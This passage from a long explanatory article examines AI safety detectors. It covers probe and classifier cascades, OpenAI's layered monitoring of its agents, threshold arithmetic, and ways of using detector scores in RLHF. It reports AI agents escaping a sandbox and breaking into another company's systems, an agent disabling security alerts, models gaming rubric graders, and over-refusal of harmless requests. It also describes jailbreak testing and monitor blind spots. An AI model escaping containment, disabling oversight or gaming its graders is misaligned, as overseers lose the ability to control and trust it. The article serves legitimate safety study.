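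The researchers ran this system as a shadow deployment on Anthropic's real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, meaning it scored exchanges without acting on them. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The paper's versions differ, and these figures and those in the table come from the first.

| System | Extra computation (older pair = 100) | High-risk attacks found by testers | Production queries refused |
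|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in computation, which fell by a factor of about 40 compared with the single exchange classifier, partly because of newer models and better engineering. The improvement in refusals depends on which system is used for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original system. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the original design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, and their two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

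The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, including those it flagged correctly. The FPR is therefore at most about 0.05%, because the system can't have flagged more harmless queries than it flagged in total. But the 0.05% doesn't measure the TPR, since nobody knows how many bad exchanges the system missed.

The researchers' evidence about misses came from people who tried to break the system. These testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to discover. None of them found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

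One success in 198,000 attempts is a good result, but the counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. If the final system were exactly as strong as the cascade of two language models, chance would produce a split at least this favourable about half the time. If it were exactly as strong as the older pair, the figure would be about 15%. The comparison is also uneven because the test questions, payments and guarded model changed between rounds. Against the cascade of two language models, the paid testers found no universal attack that answered every question in full, but experts outside the bounty programme did find universal attacks, with much effort and automated tools. A similar result for the final system therefore doesn't rule out such an attack.

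Google's cascade gives its probe more authority. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, τ1 and τ2, on the probe's score s:

- If s ≤ τ1, the prompt passes.
- If τ1 < s < τ2, a language model reads the prompt and its verdict stands.
- If s ≥ τ2, the system flags the prompt without asking the language model.

Where attacks are rare, the upper threshold saves little computation because few prompts score that high, but it may improve accuracy. The error rate rose when the researchers sent more prompts to the language model than the best setting would have, which suggests that the model sometimes changed correct verdicts to wrong ones.

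Kramár and colleagues measured this with the weighted error described earlier, which penalises false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04% when it read every prompt. Their chosen probe had an error of 2.64% and cost over 10,000 times less. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either alone. They also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Sending Flash 8% of prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as sending it all of them, if the prompts were of average length, so the cascade with the lower cost presumably sends fewer or shorter prompts.

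The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the evidence better supports matching Flash's accuracy at a small fraction of the cost than exceeding it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, did worse than Flash at every level of spending, even though the researchers ignored the cost of its reasoning. Google has put probes informed by this work into live versions of Gemini, but these figures come from test sets of cyberattack requests, so they are weaker evidence about live traffic than Anthropic's month of shadow deployment.

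### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

Both cascades look for people misusing a model, as *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out, and neither addresses a model that misbehaves on its own. OpenAI's internal monitoring has that purpose. It mainly watches agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, for instance by writing and running code. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out four layers followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* gives the details:

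- **Layer 0, activation probes.** OpenAI tunes them to catch as many real cases as possible and accepts false alarms in return. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag.
- **Layer 1, a reviewing model.** It reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
- **Layer 2, investigating agents.** They reconstruct what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to check it. A security investigator looks for cases that need intervention, such as an agent leaving its sandbox, the closed environment where it is supposed to work. An alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.
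- **Layer 3, automated investigation.** For sensitive workloads, OpenAI's software compares the agent's transcript with outside evidence such as network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

Neither Anthropic's nor Google's cascade uses network logs, which record a connection whether or not the agent mentions it. An investigator who has these logs depends less on the agent's own account.

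When paging is switched on, high-priority security alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts also pause the affected workload automatically. However, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which an agent disabled security alerts. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent thought the instruction covered the alerts too.

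OpenAI skips the probes and uses the reviewing model directly for reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models and for internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. This avoids the risk of a probe missing something, but OpenAI has to pay for a language model to review all of the work. The model does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Since one turn can last a long time, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

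More frequent checks shorten the delay but give the detector more chances to be wrong. If a reviewer wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless turns, independently of one another, it will flag about 9.5% of harmless 200-turn agent runs at least once. A false positive rate that seems tiny for a chatbot can therefore be a problem for agents, and a rate for either is hard to interpret without its unit, such as per turn or per run.

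The random 5% is used to check the probes. According to a Spanish-language report, Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company sends it for review because it is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In the invented case above, sampling 5% of the exchanges that the first detector did not flag would add about 47,000 checks, nearly as many as the flagged exchanges already require. If the detector had missed one bad exchange, the sample would have a 5% chance of including it; if it had missed 40, the chance of including at least one would be 87%. The sample can therefore reveal a large blind spot but will usually miss a small one, and it helps only if the reviewing model detects what the probes missed.

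OpenAI expanded this system after its agents escaped their sandbox during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in those evaluations, according to Diario TI, so no choice of threshold would have helped. The monitoring now covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most workloads for models that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking.

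OpenAI then replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. It says that in the replay the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene, according to a quote in the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

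This is OpenAI's own claim, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had also strengthened the system in response to this incident, so the replay doesn't test it on an unfamiliar case. The replay doesn't measure false alarms either, because a system that sent an alert every half hour regardless of what happened would also pass.

A live case from September is better evidence. An OpenAI model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most capable models while it strengthened their containment. The case shows that the whole process, from detection to human decision, can work quickly, but one success doesn't show how often the monitors miss something.

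### Who pays for a mistake, and where to set the threshold

When a detector wrongly stops an answer, the user loses it, and some users are far more likely to be affected than others. Suppose 10,000 of the million exchanges concern microbiology, and these account for 400 of the 500 false alarms. The detector then wrongly stops 4% of the microbiology exchanges and 0.01% of the rest, while the overall FPR is still 0.05%. Real detectors can also be uneven. Kramár and colleagues' probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary prompts.

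When a false alarm leads only to a review, the user may never notice, but someone has to review the case and may read a private conversation. For some outside deployments of its most capable models, OpenAI does not routinely send flagged cases to its own reviewers. Where the software allows it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user information to review, and business customers can send alerts to their own security teams.

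Anthropic launched a similar arrangement as a public beta in November 2026. Automated monitoring looks for harmful patterns across many requests, and the customer's security team investigates the flags, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic's staff can't read them. This protects privacy, but the customer has to investigate the false alarms.

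A miss often harms someone outside the exchange, such as the victim of a weapon or a cyberattack, who has no say over the detector's threshold. Invented facts and deception usually harm the user, who often doesn't know it. Users complain about false alarms, but a miss may never come to light, so an operator who relies on complaints will tend to set the threshold too high.

A simple calculation shows how the right threshold depends on the action. Let p be the probability that a flagged case is bad, B the harm that acting prevents if it is, and C the cost of acting if it is harmless. Acting is worthwhile when p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means when

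p > C / (B + C).

Suppose acting on a bad case prevents 1,000 units of harm, and let p be the probability that a case is bad. If reviewing a harmless case does 1 unit of harm, a review is worthwhile when p exceeds about 0.1%. If wrongly stopping an answer does 100 units, stopping is worthwhile only when p exceeds about 9%. The same detector can therefore use a low threshold for review and a much higher one for stopping. A reviewer can also correct the detector's mistake before it affects the user, which is impossible with an immediate stop. Pausing an agent falls between the two, because a false alarm delays the work but leaves it intact.

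To use this rule, an operator needs scores that match real probabilities in live traffic. A detector trained on equal numbers of good and bad examples won't provide these without adjustment. The operator should also check the cases closest to the threshold, because the average can hide poor precision there. In the opening example, 15% of flags are right on average, but the flags that barely cross the threshold are probably right less often. If fewer than 9% of those are right, the operator should raise the threshold for stopping.

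Mistakes also have to be weighed per case. Kramár and colleagues' error measure gives the FPR on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks, so how it weighs a single false alarm against a single miss depends on how common attacks are. With 100 attacks in a million prompts, one percentage point of FPR means 9,999 false alarms, while one percentage point of missed attacks means one attack. The weights then treat one missed attack as equal to about 1,000 false alarms, which by the formula gives a threshold of 0.1%. With only 10 attacks in a million, they treat it as equal to about 10,000. An operator who copied these weights to a service with rarer attacks would accept many more false alarms for each attack caught, perhaps without meaning to.

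When a safeguard stops an answer, the developer also learns less about how the model would have acted without it, as OpenAI notes in *How we measure alignment*. Reviewing the episode afterwards lets the developer see all of it, including whether the agent corrected itself, but if the alarm was right, the harm may already have happened. That risk justifies stopping a possible weapons recipe at a lower probability that the alarm is right than a doubtful edit to a test file, which staff can undo the next day.

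## By what routes can a detector's verdict enter RLHF?

A developer can use a detector's verdict at any stage of RLHF. In pipeline order, they can remove flagged examples from the training data, show the flags to the people who compare answers, subtract a penalty from the reward, keep the detector's average score under a limit, or sample several answers and keep the one with the best combined reward and detector score. These routes differ in how strongly training optimizes against the detector and in whether a person reviews a flag before the model learns from it.

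Take an invented case. A user asks for an opinion on a weak essay, and a detector looks for flattery. The model might give any of four answers:

| Answer | Reward r | Detector score s |
|---|---|---|
| A: praises the essay lavishly | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| B: praises the two things it does well, then explains its faults | 2.4 | 0.55 |
| C: lists merits and faults drily | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| D: declines to judge | 1.0 | 0.05 |

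At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags A and B. B is the best of the four, and its flag is a false alarm. Without a detector, RLHF favours A.

### Removing flagged examples from the data

Here the detector scores the data before training starts, and the developer drops whatever reaches the threshold. With comparison data, one possible rule is to keep a pair only if s(preferred answer) < τ. The four answers form six pairs, and A or B is the preferred answer in five of them. Only the pair in which C beats D is kept, so the model learns to favour C. It doesn't learn that A is worse than C, because no remaining pair contains A.

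A detector used to clean training data can be slow, because no user is waiting for an answer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, suggests using a small guard model in the live service and a much larger one to clean the data. If a developer uses the same detector for both jobs, the kinds of text it misses in the data will also get past it in the live service.

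Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, built a detector to find the preference pairs that made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests under certain conditions. They compared the model's activations before and after DPO training to get a direction for the behaviour that training had introduced. For each preference pair, they then took the difference in activations between the preferred and the rejected answer, and ranked the pairs by comparing this difference with the direction. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%.

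Many of these pairs were mislabelled: the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri therefore also tried swapping the labels instead of removing the pairs, which cut the behaviour by 78%. In the invented case, a swap would turn "A beats C" into "C beats A", so the model would learn what is wrong with A. But swapping 30,000 pairs also lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, and smaller swaps did worse than removal.

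*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the same method did not reduce sycophancy at all, even with twice as many pairs (60,000) filtered out. The researchers conclude that the data encode the behaviour diffusely and that no small set of examples causes it. Filtering can remove a few thousand bad examples, but it can't do much about a slight lean towards agreement in nearly every example in the dataset.

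A detector can also label the preference data by itself. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), a probe trained on 500 comments scored answers from a small model, Gemma-3-1B, and those scores determined which answer in each DPO pair was labelled as preferred. No person compares the answers, so the probe's mistakes become training labels.

### Showing flags to the people who compare answers

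A developer can also keep answer A in the data and show its flag to the labellers. Suppose a labeller takes k points off any answer whose flag they believe. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of preferring A to C becomes

P(A preferred to C) = σ(r(A) − r(C) − k × (f(A) − f(C))),

where f is 1 for a flag the labeller believes and 0 otherwise. Without flags, labellers choose A over C 73% of the time, because A leads by one point. With k = 2, they choose it only 27% of the time. A labeller who reads B carefully will notice that its praise is accurate and ignore the flag, so B keeps its 2.4 points and wins. No other route favours B here.

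The reward model then learns from these choices, and the policy learns from the reward model, so the policy never trains against the detector directly. This can lose information, because a reward model takes only text as input, while a probe's flag may depend on activations. If flagged and unflagged answers have similar text, the reward model can only give them all part of the penalty.

All of this depends on labellers checking the flags. If they believe every flag, B drops to 0.4 points and C wins, just as with filtering. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which people corrected an AI system's annotations. Those most favourable to AI left more of its mistakes in place, while those less favourable wrongly changed more correct annotations but were more accurate overall. Paying the best performers extra made no meaningful difference. The task had objectively correct answers,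 and more than half of the annotators skipped the survey on attitudes, so these results are only suggestive for judgments about flattery or deception.

Labellers' judgments are noisy too. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from existing RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). Human review may therefore correct some of a detector's mistakes but add others.

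Automatic scores can also be used only to decide where human attention should go. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that when AI ratings clearly separated two answers, human raters also agreed more with each other. It suggests assigning fewer raters to such pairs and more to the ambiguous ones. Labellers then don't need to see any verdict that might sway them. Researchers have also put a lie detector's verdicts into the labelling step.

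### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

During reinforcement learning, the detector can score each new answer, and the reward becomes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × s(x, y),

where λ sets the price of a high detector score. The favoured answer depends heavily on λ:

| Answer | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **3.00** | **2.10** | 1.20 | −6.00 |
| B | 2.40 | 1.85 | 1.30 | −3.10 |
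| C | 2.00 | 1.80 | **1.60** | 0.00 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | **0.50** |

Answer A scores highest until λ reaches about 1.4, and C scores highest from there to about 6.7. Above that, the model scores highest by declining to judge anything. B never scores highest at any λ. The strength of the KL penalty, β, determines how strongly the optimal policy favours the highest-scoring answer. If the reference model gives all four answers equal probability and λ = 2, the optimal policy writes C 34% of the time with β = 1 and 94% of the time with β = 0.1.

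The detector term can take other forms. Ball and Haupt's proposal, for instance, uses an answer's distance from the threshold. OpenAI published a version with about twenty terms in 2024, when Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, described how they had split a safety policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

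R(x, y) = r(x, y) + Σ w_i × φ_i(x, y),

where most of the φ_i are these probabilities and each w_i is a learned weight, which is negative for unwanted features. The reward model r had learned only from comparisons of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests among them.

To find the weights, the researchers needed answers of known quality. They had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and one answer with the forbidden content. They then chose the weights to minimise the average of

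max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer)),

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. If r gives 2.5 to the forbidden answer and 1.0 to the refusal, for example, the rules have to contribute at least 2.5 points in the refusal's favour. With so few weights, the fitting takes minutes on a laptop. The only human labels in the procedure were on 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

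They compared the resulting model with one trained only for helpfulness and one whose training also included human safety labels:

| Training | No forbidden content, human evaluation | Harmless requests not refused, human evaluation | No forbidden content, unsafe WildChat requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

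Mu and colleagues stress a combined score (F1) for the first two columns. The model trained with rule-based rewards scores 97.1, and the one trained with human safety labels scores 91.7. But the combined score is a poor guide to safety, because the helpfulness-only model scores 95.8 despite producing forbidden content for nearly a third of the unsafe WildChat requests. On the unsafe WildChat requests, the model with rule-based rewards produced forbidden content about twenty times as often as the one with human labels. The method clearly led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests, but it also made the model somewhat less safe.

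In its first run, the human-labelled baseline refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because the comparison data contained too few examples that ranked such refusals low. The researchers had to repair the data. They used rules partly because changing a rule is easier than relabelling thousands of comparisons. But applying the rules requires a capable grader. On the 518 labelled answers, the largest grader was right 94% of the time and the smallest 44%, and models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

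Since then, this approach has grown into rubric-based rewards. A language model grades each response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria sometimes written for a single prompt, and the grade serves as the reward. Developers have used rubrics for medical and scientific reasoning and for following instructions, and *RUBAS* (2026) extends them to agent safety by grading an agent's whole sequence of actions. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models had already shown early signs of gaming their rubric graders, but no one had given a systematic account of the problem.

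### Holding the average score under a limit

A fixed λ has to be right before training begins. It also sets no limit on the detector score, as *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robots, points out, so a high enough reward can still outweigh any violation. The alternative is to choose the limit and let training find λ:

maximise the average of r, subject to the average of s ≤ d.

The usual method turns this constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight, λ, called the Lagrange multiplier. The policy trains to maximise r − λ × (s − d) for a while, and then the software adjusts λ. It raises λ if the average score is above d and lowers it, though never past zero, if the average is below d.

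In the invented case, let d = 0.3 and start with λ = 1. The policy favours A, the average score climbs towards 0.9, and λ rises. Once λ passes 1.43, C overtakes A, the average drops towards 0.2, and λ falls again. The best mixture that meets the limit is C six times in seven and A once, because 6/7 × 0.2 + 1/7 × 0.9 = 0.3. A policy with this mixture still flatters one user in seven, because the limit applies only to the average.

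Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this approach to RLHF in *Safe RLHF*, where they applied it to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. They wanted every answer to be harmless, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average harmfulness instead. In two of their three rounds of training, they set that limit well on the safe side of the boundary between harmless and harmful, which leaves less room for bad answers.

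Dai and colleagues asked labellers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Labellers marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories, then ranked the answers once for each quality. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give a single overall preference. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The safety data trained a "cost model", which gives an answer y a cost c(y) and minimises

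−log σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)) − log σ(h₁ × c(y₁)) − log σ(h₂ × c(y₂)).

y₁ is the answer that labellers ranked as more harmful, and h is +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term, the Bradley-Terry loss, trains the cost model to rank answers by harmfulness. The other two terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so the cost model is also a detector with its threshold at zero. On test data from the third round, it correctly classified 86% of answers as safe or unsafe.

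The multiplier follows the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit).

With α = 0.04 (the value in the later rounds), λ = 1 and an average cost 2 points above the limit, λ rises to 1.08. If the excess stays the same, the next step takes it to 1.18. Each step is larger than the last, so a persistent violation is soon heavily penalised.

Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, as judged by the labellers, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. The multiplier can't explain all of this improvement, because each round also added new human comparisons, and the later rounds added prompts from researchers who had deliberately attacked the model. Dai and colleagues isolated the multiplier's effect better by comparing it with fixed penalties at seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The low and high weights sacrificed either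 helpfulness or harmlessness for the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

Dai and colleagues also replaced the cost model with the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier, which is the closest test of an off-the-shelf detector. This improved harmlessness much less than the cost model did. They argue that rankings set the direction of optimisation, while safety labels help balance helpfulness against harmlessness during training. A classifier has learned only to separate safe from unsafe answers, so its output may change little when a very harmful answer becomes somewhat less harmful.

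Later researchers have kept the basic scheme and changed its parts. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that also take images, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several other variants. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO does without reinforcement learning. The paper's own method trades reward against cost while the model writes, without changing the model's weights. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a different update rule, meant to make the final policy converge instead of oscillating around the solution. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still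 uses the 2023 version's objective and published cost model as a test case.

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a ready-made detector measures whether a model stays within its limits. Han set separate limits on harmful help and needless refusals for a small model that reads images and text. The multiplier, λ, is adjusted by comparing the detector's average score with the limit, but a detector can rank answers well and still have an average far from the true rate. In that case, "the mean bias, not the budget" determines how λ changes. Suppose the limit is 2% harmful answers and the software counts flags. If the detector flags 5% of harmless answers, the count stays above 2% even when the model does nothing wrong, and λ keeps rising. If it never flags harmless answers but catches only a fifth of harmful ones, a true rate of 8% is measured as 1.6%, and λ falls towards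 zero.

Han found a further problem: standard GRPO can cancel out the penalty multiplier, λ. It subtracts the average reward of the answers to a prompt, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose two answers have equal rewards but detector scores of 0 and 1. Their penalised rewards differ by λ, but they become +1 and −1 after the division whether λ is 0.1 or 10. Han's method leaves λ out of the division and corrects the detector's scores against answers that a separate judge has labelled. The multiplier for needless refusals kept climbing without this correction but stayed near zero with it.

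### Choosing the best of several samples

The last route needs no reinforcement learning. The model writes n answers, and the software keeps the one with the highest r − λ × s. If the developer only does this when serving users, the model's weights don't change. Fine-tuning the model on the selected answers, known as rejection sampling, builds the preference into the weights.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used this route against flattery. Their probe reads the activations of the reward model, not those of the model that writes the answers. They reasoned that a reward model may represent flattery internally even while rewarding it. The probe is a single layer, trained on 398 labelled examples of four kinds:

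- 100 multiple-choice questions of opinion, in which agreeing with the user counted as flattery.
- 100 factual questions about film reviews, in which agreeing counted only if the user was wrong. Without these, the probe would have learned to penalise all agreement.
- 106 answers to open questions designed to tempt a model into flattery.
- 92 comments on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike.

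At the layer they chose, the probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. They set λ so that the standard deviation of λ × s across samples was 0.75 times that of the reward. For the four essay answers, this rule gives λ ≈ 1.66, and C wins narrowly over A.

As a test, OpenChat-3.5, an open language model, commented on 300 poems. For each poem, the user gave no opinion, claimed to like it or claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 judged whether the stated opinion had made the comment more positive than the neutral one. The measure of flattery is how often "I like it" made the comment more positive, minus how often "I dislike it" did. This difference is near zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion and 100 points for a complete flatterer.

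With an open reward model called UltraRM, the gap widened as n rose to 32, so choosing by reward alone produced more flattery. With the penalty, the gap narrowed as n rose. With another reward model, Starling-RM, choosing by reward alone already reduced flattery, and the penalty reduced it further. Whether choosing by reward alone increases flattery therefore depends on the reward model.

The poem test closely resembles the fourth set of training examples, so it doesn't show how the penalty would affect flattery about politics or medical decisions. Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off between reducing flattery and maintaining overall quality for later work. They ran no reinforcement learning, so the policy never had thousands of training steps in which to find answers that the probe misjudges.

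Selection alone can still fail. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a robot controller that chose among candidate actions using features from inside its own network. The chosen actions scored much higher on those features than randomly chosen ones, but according to the paper's subtitle, the robot did not succeed more often.

### Probe features as a reward against invented facts

In February 2026, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, put probes into a full reinforcement learning run. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies what models represent internally, and the results are their own claims in a preprint. Their target was invented facts in long answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. The system works in four steps:

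1. One probe finds each checkable claim in the answer, and another estimates whether the claim is invented.
2. When a claim looks invented, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes the change.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. During training, both read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model using the product of this score and two marks from the original model, for readability and for staying on topic.

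The reward is a product, so high marks on some parts can't make up for a very low mark on another. The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. The researchers also used the constraint method, with a learned multiplier that steers the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. They expected the model to favour retractions otherwise, because retractions are easier.

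The headline result is 58% fewer invented facts, but most of this reduction happens while the probes are running alongside the model:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model invents less by itself | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer make the rest of it more careful | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions fix invented claims directly | 13 |

These figures also rely on using the same probes to choose the best of 32 proposed changes each time. When the researchers kept the changes out of the answer as the model wrote it, the reduction was 31%. The original model, with no reinforcement learning, achieved about the same reduction when the probes monitored it and it put its corrections into the answer. Users who run the trained model without the probes get the 10% reduction.

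The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's invented claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. The probes' main advantage is price. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer, and most of its benchmark scores barely changed. But Gemini also judged the final results, using the same instructions and tools it had used to label the training data. The researchers checked samples by hand, but any mistake that Gemini makes consistently could still count as a success.

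According to Goodfire's announcement, *Features as Rewards*, the probe still works as a monitor after training. The preprint supports this with one run, in which the changes selected using the reward probes were equally good whether the probes read the original model's activations or the trained model's. Prasad and colleagues attribute this to the frozen copy but acknowledge that longer training might change the result.

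A student project at Stanford, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), found the opposite on a smaller scale. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a probe to detect whether a small model had solved an arithmetic puzzle, and it was almost perfectly accurate. When they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. A probe that is accurate on existing answers may therefore still make a poor reward.

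### Pressure on the detector, and the people in between

The five routes expose a detector's mistakes to very different amounts of optimisation:

| Route | Favoured essay answer | What the detector scores | Human judgement after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | C | A fixed data set, once | None |
| Flags for labellers | B, if they check | A fixed data set, once | A person decides each comparison |
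| Penalty | C, with λ = 2 | Every answer the policy writes in training | None |
| Limit on the average | C, with A one time in seven | Every answer the policy writes in training | None |
| Best of n | C, with λ ≈ 1.66 | n answers per prompt | None |

Filtering puts the least pressure on the detector, because the policy gets no reward for a low score. Pressure can still build up if the developer repeatedly samples new data from the trained model and filters it again. When labellers see the flags, training optimises the policy strongly against the reward model, but the detector influences the policy only through how labellers interpreted its verdicts.

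For the other routes, suppose the model writes a certain bad answer once in a million times, and the detector wrongly scores it as excellent. Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as likely, so with n = 32 this one appears at most 32 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. With β = 0.1, the factor of about 22,000 for a lead of one reward point would raise this answer to roughly 2% of the output, even though it was originally too rare to appear in any test of the detector.

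A limit on the average usually puts less pressure on the detector than a large fixed penalty, because λ falls once the policy meets the limit. But if the detector's false alarms alone exceed the limit, the policy can meet it only by avoiding those false alarms, and the pressure keeps growing throughout training.

People have some influence on every route, but mostly before the detector gives its verdict. Dai and colleagues' cost model learned from human rankings, Mu and colleagues wrote their rules and labelled 518 answers, and in each case somebody chose the penalty or the limit. None of these people saw the answers that the policy wrote during training. A labeller who sees the flags can overrule one on a particular answer, which is how B survives, but this takes a person's time for every comparison. The reinforcement learning routes are attractive largely because they avoid this work.

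## How are a model and its detector fitted to each other?

A detector is most reliable on the kind of answers it learned from, but training a model changes the kind of answers it writes. Developers can train the model to write answers that the detector judges accurately, or they can keep retraining the detector to suit the current model.

### Training the model for the filter it will face

Ball and Haupt call their version of the first approach Boundary Guidance. They argue that training a model only to avoid its filter pushes answers towards the threshold, where the filter makes most of its mistakes. Take a user who asks how car thieves work, a filter with a threshold of 0.5, and four possible answers. The numbers are invented:

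| Answer | Usefulness | Filter score | Reward for avoiding the filter | Reward under Boundary Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Broad overview with advice on protecting a car | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Overview with some practical detail | 0.80 | 0.48 | **0.80** | 0.82 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0 | **1.37** |

The fourth column shows a reward based on usefulness, with zero for any flagged answer. The third answer gets the highest reward, although its detector score is only 0.02 below the threshold. A slight rewording might raise that score to 0.52, and the filter would then block a practically identical answer.

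This pull towards the threshold requires a reward that depends only on whether the filter acts. If the developer instead subtracts the score itself, as in the penalty route described earlier, every reduction in the score raises the reward, so the second answer gets a reward of 0.55 and the third gets 0.32. The argument is therefore weaker for that kind of penalty.

Ball and Haupt support their argument with a theorem about the value of the whole system, model and filter together. It makes three assumptions:

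- As the score rises, letting the answer through never becomes more valuable.
- As the score rises, blocking the answer never becomes less valuable.
- The threshold is where passing and blocking are worth the same.

The system's value is then lowest at the threshold and never falls as the score moves away from it in either direction. The first two assumptions hold under simpler conditions, mainly that a higher score means a higher probability of harm. The third matters less than it seems to, because even if the operator puts the threshold in the wrong place, the worst answers still lie next to it, on one side or the other.

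But the theorem doesn't make the two directions equally good. Suppose delivering a harmless answer is worth 1 and delivering a harmful one −9, while blocking a harmless answer is worth −1 and blocking a harmful one 0. If p is the probability of harm, passing is worth 1 − 10p and blocking is worth p − 1. They are equal at p of about 18%, where both are worth about −0.82. Certainty in either direction is better than this, but a certainly harmless answer is worth 1, while a certainly harmful one, which the filter blocks, is worth only 0.

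The reward in Boundary Guidance ignores this difference:

R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|,

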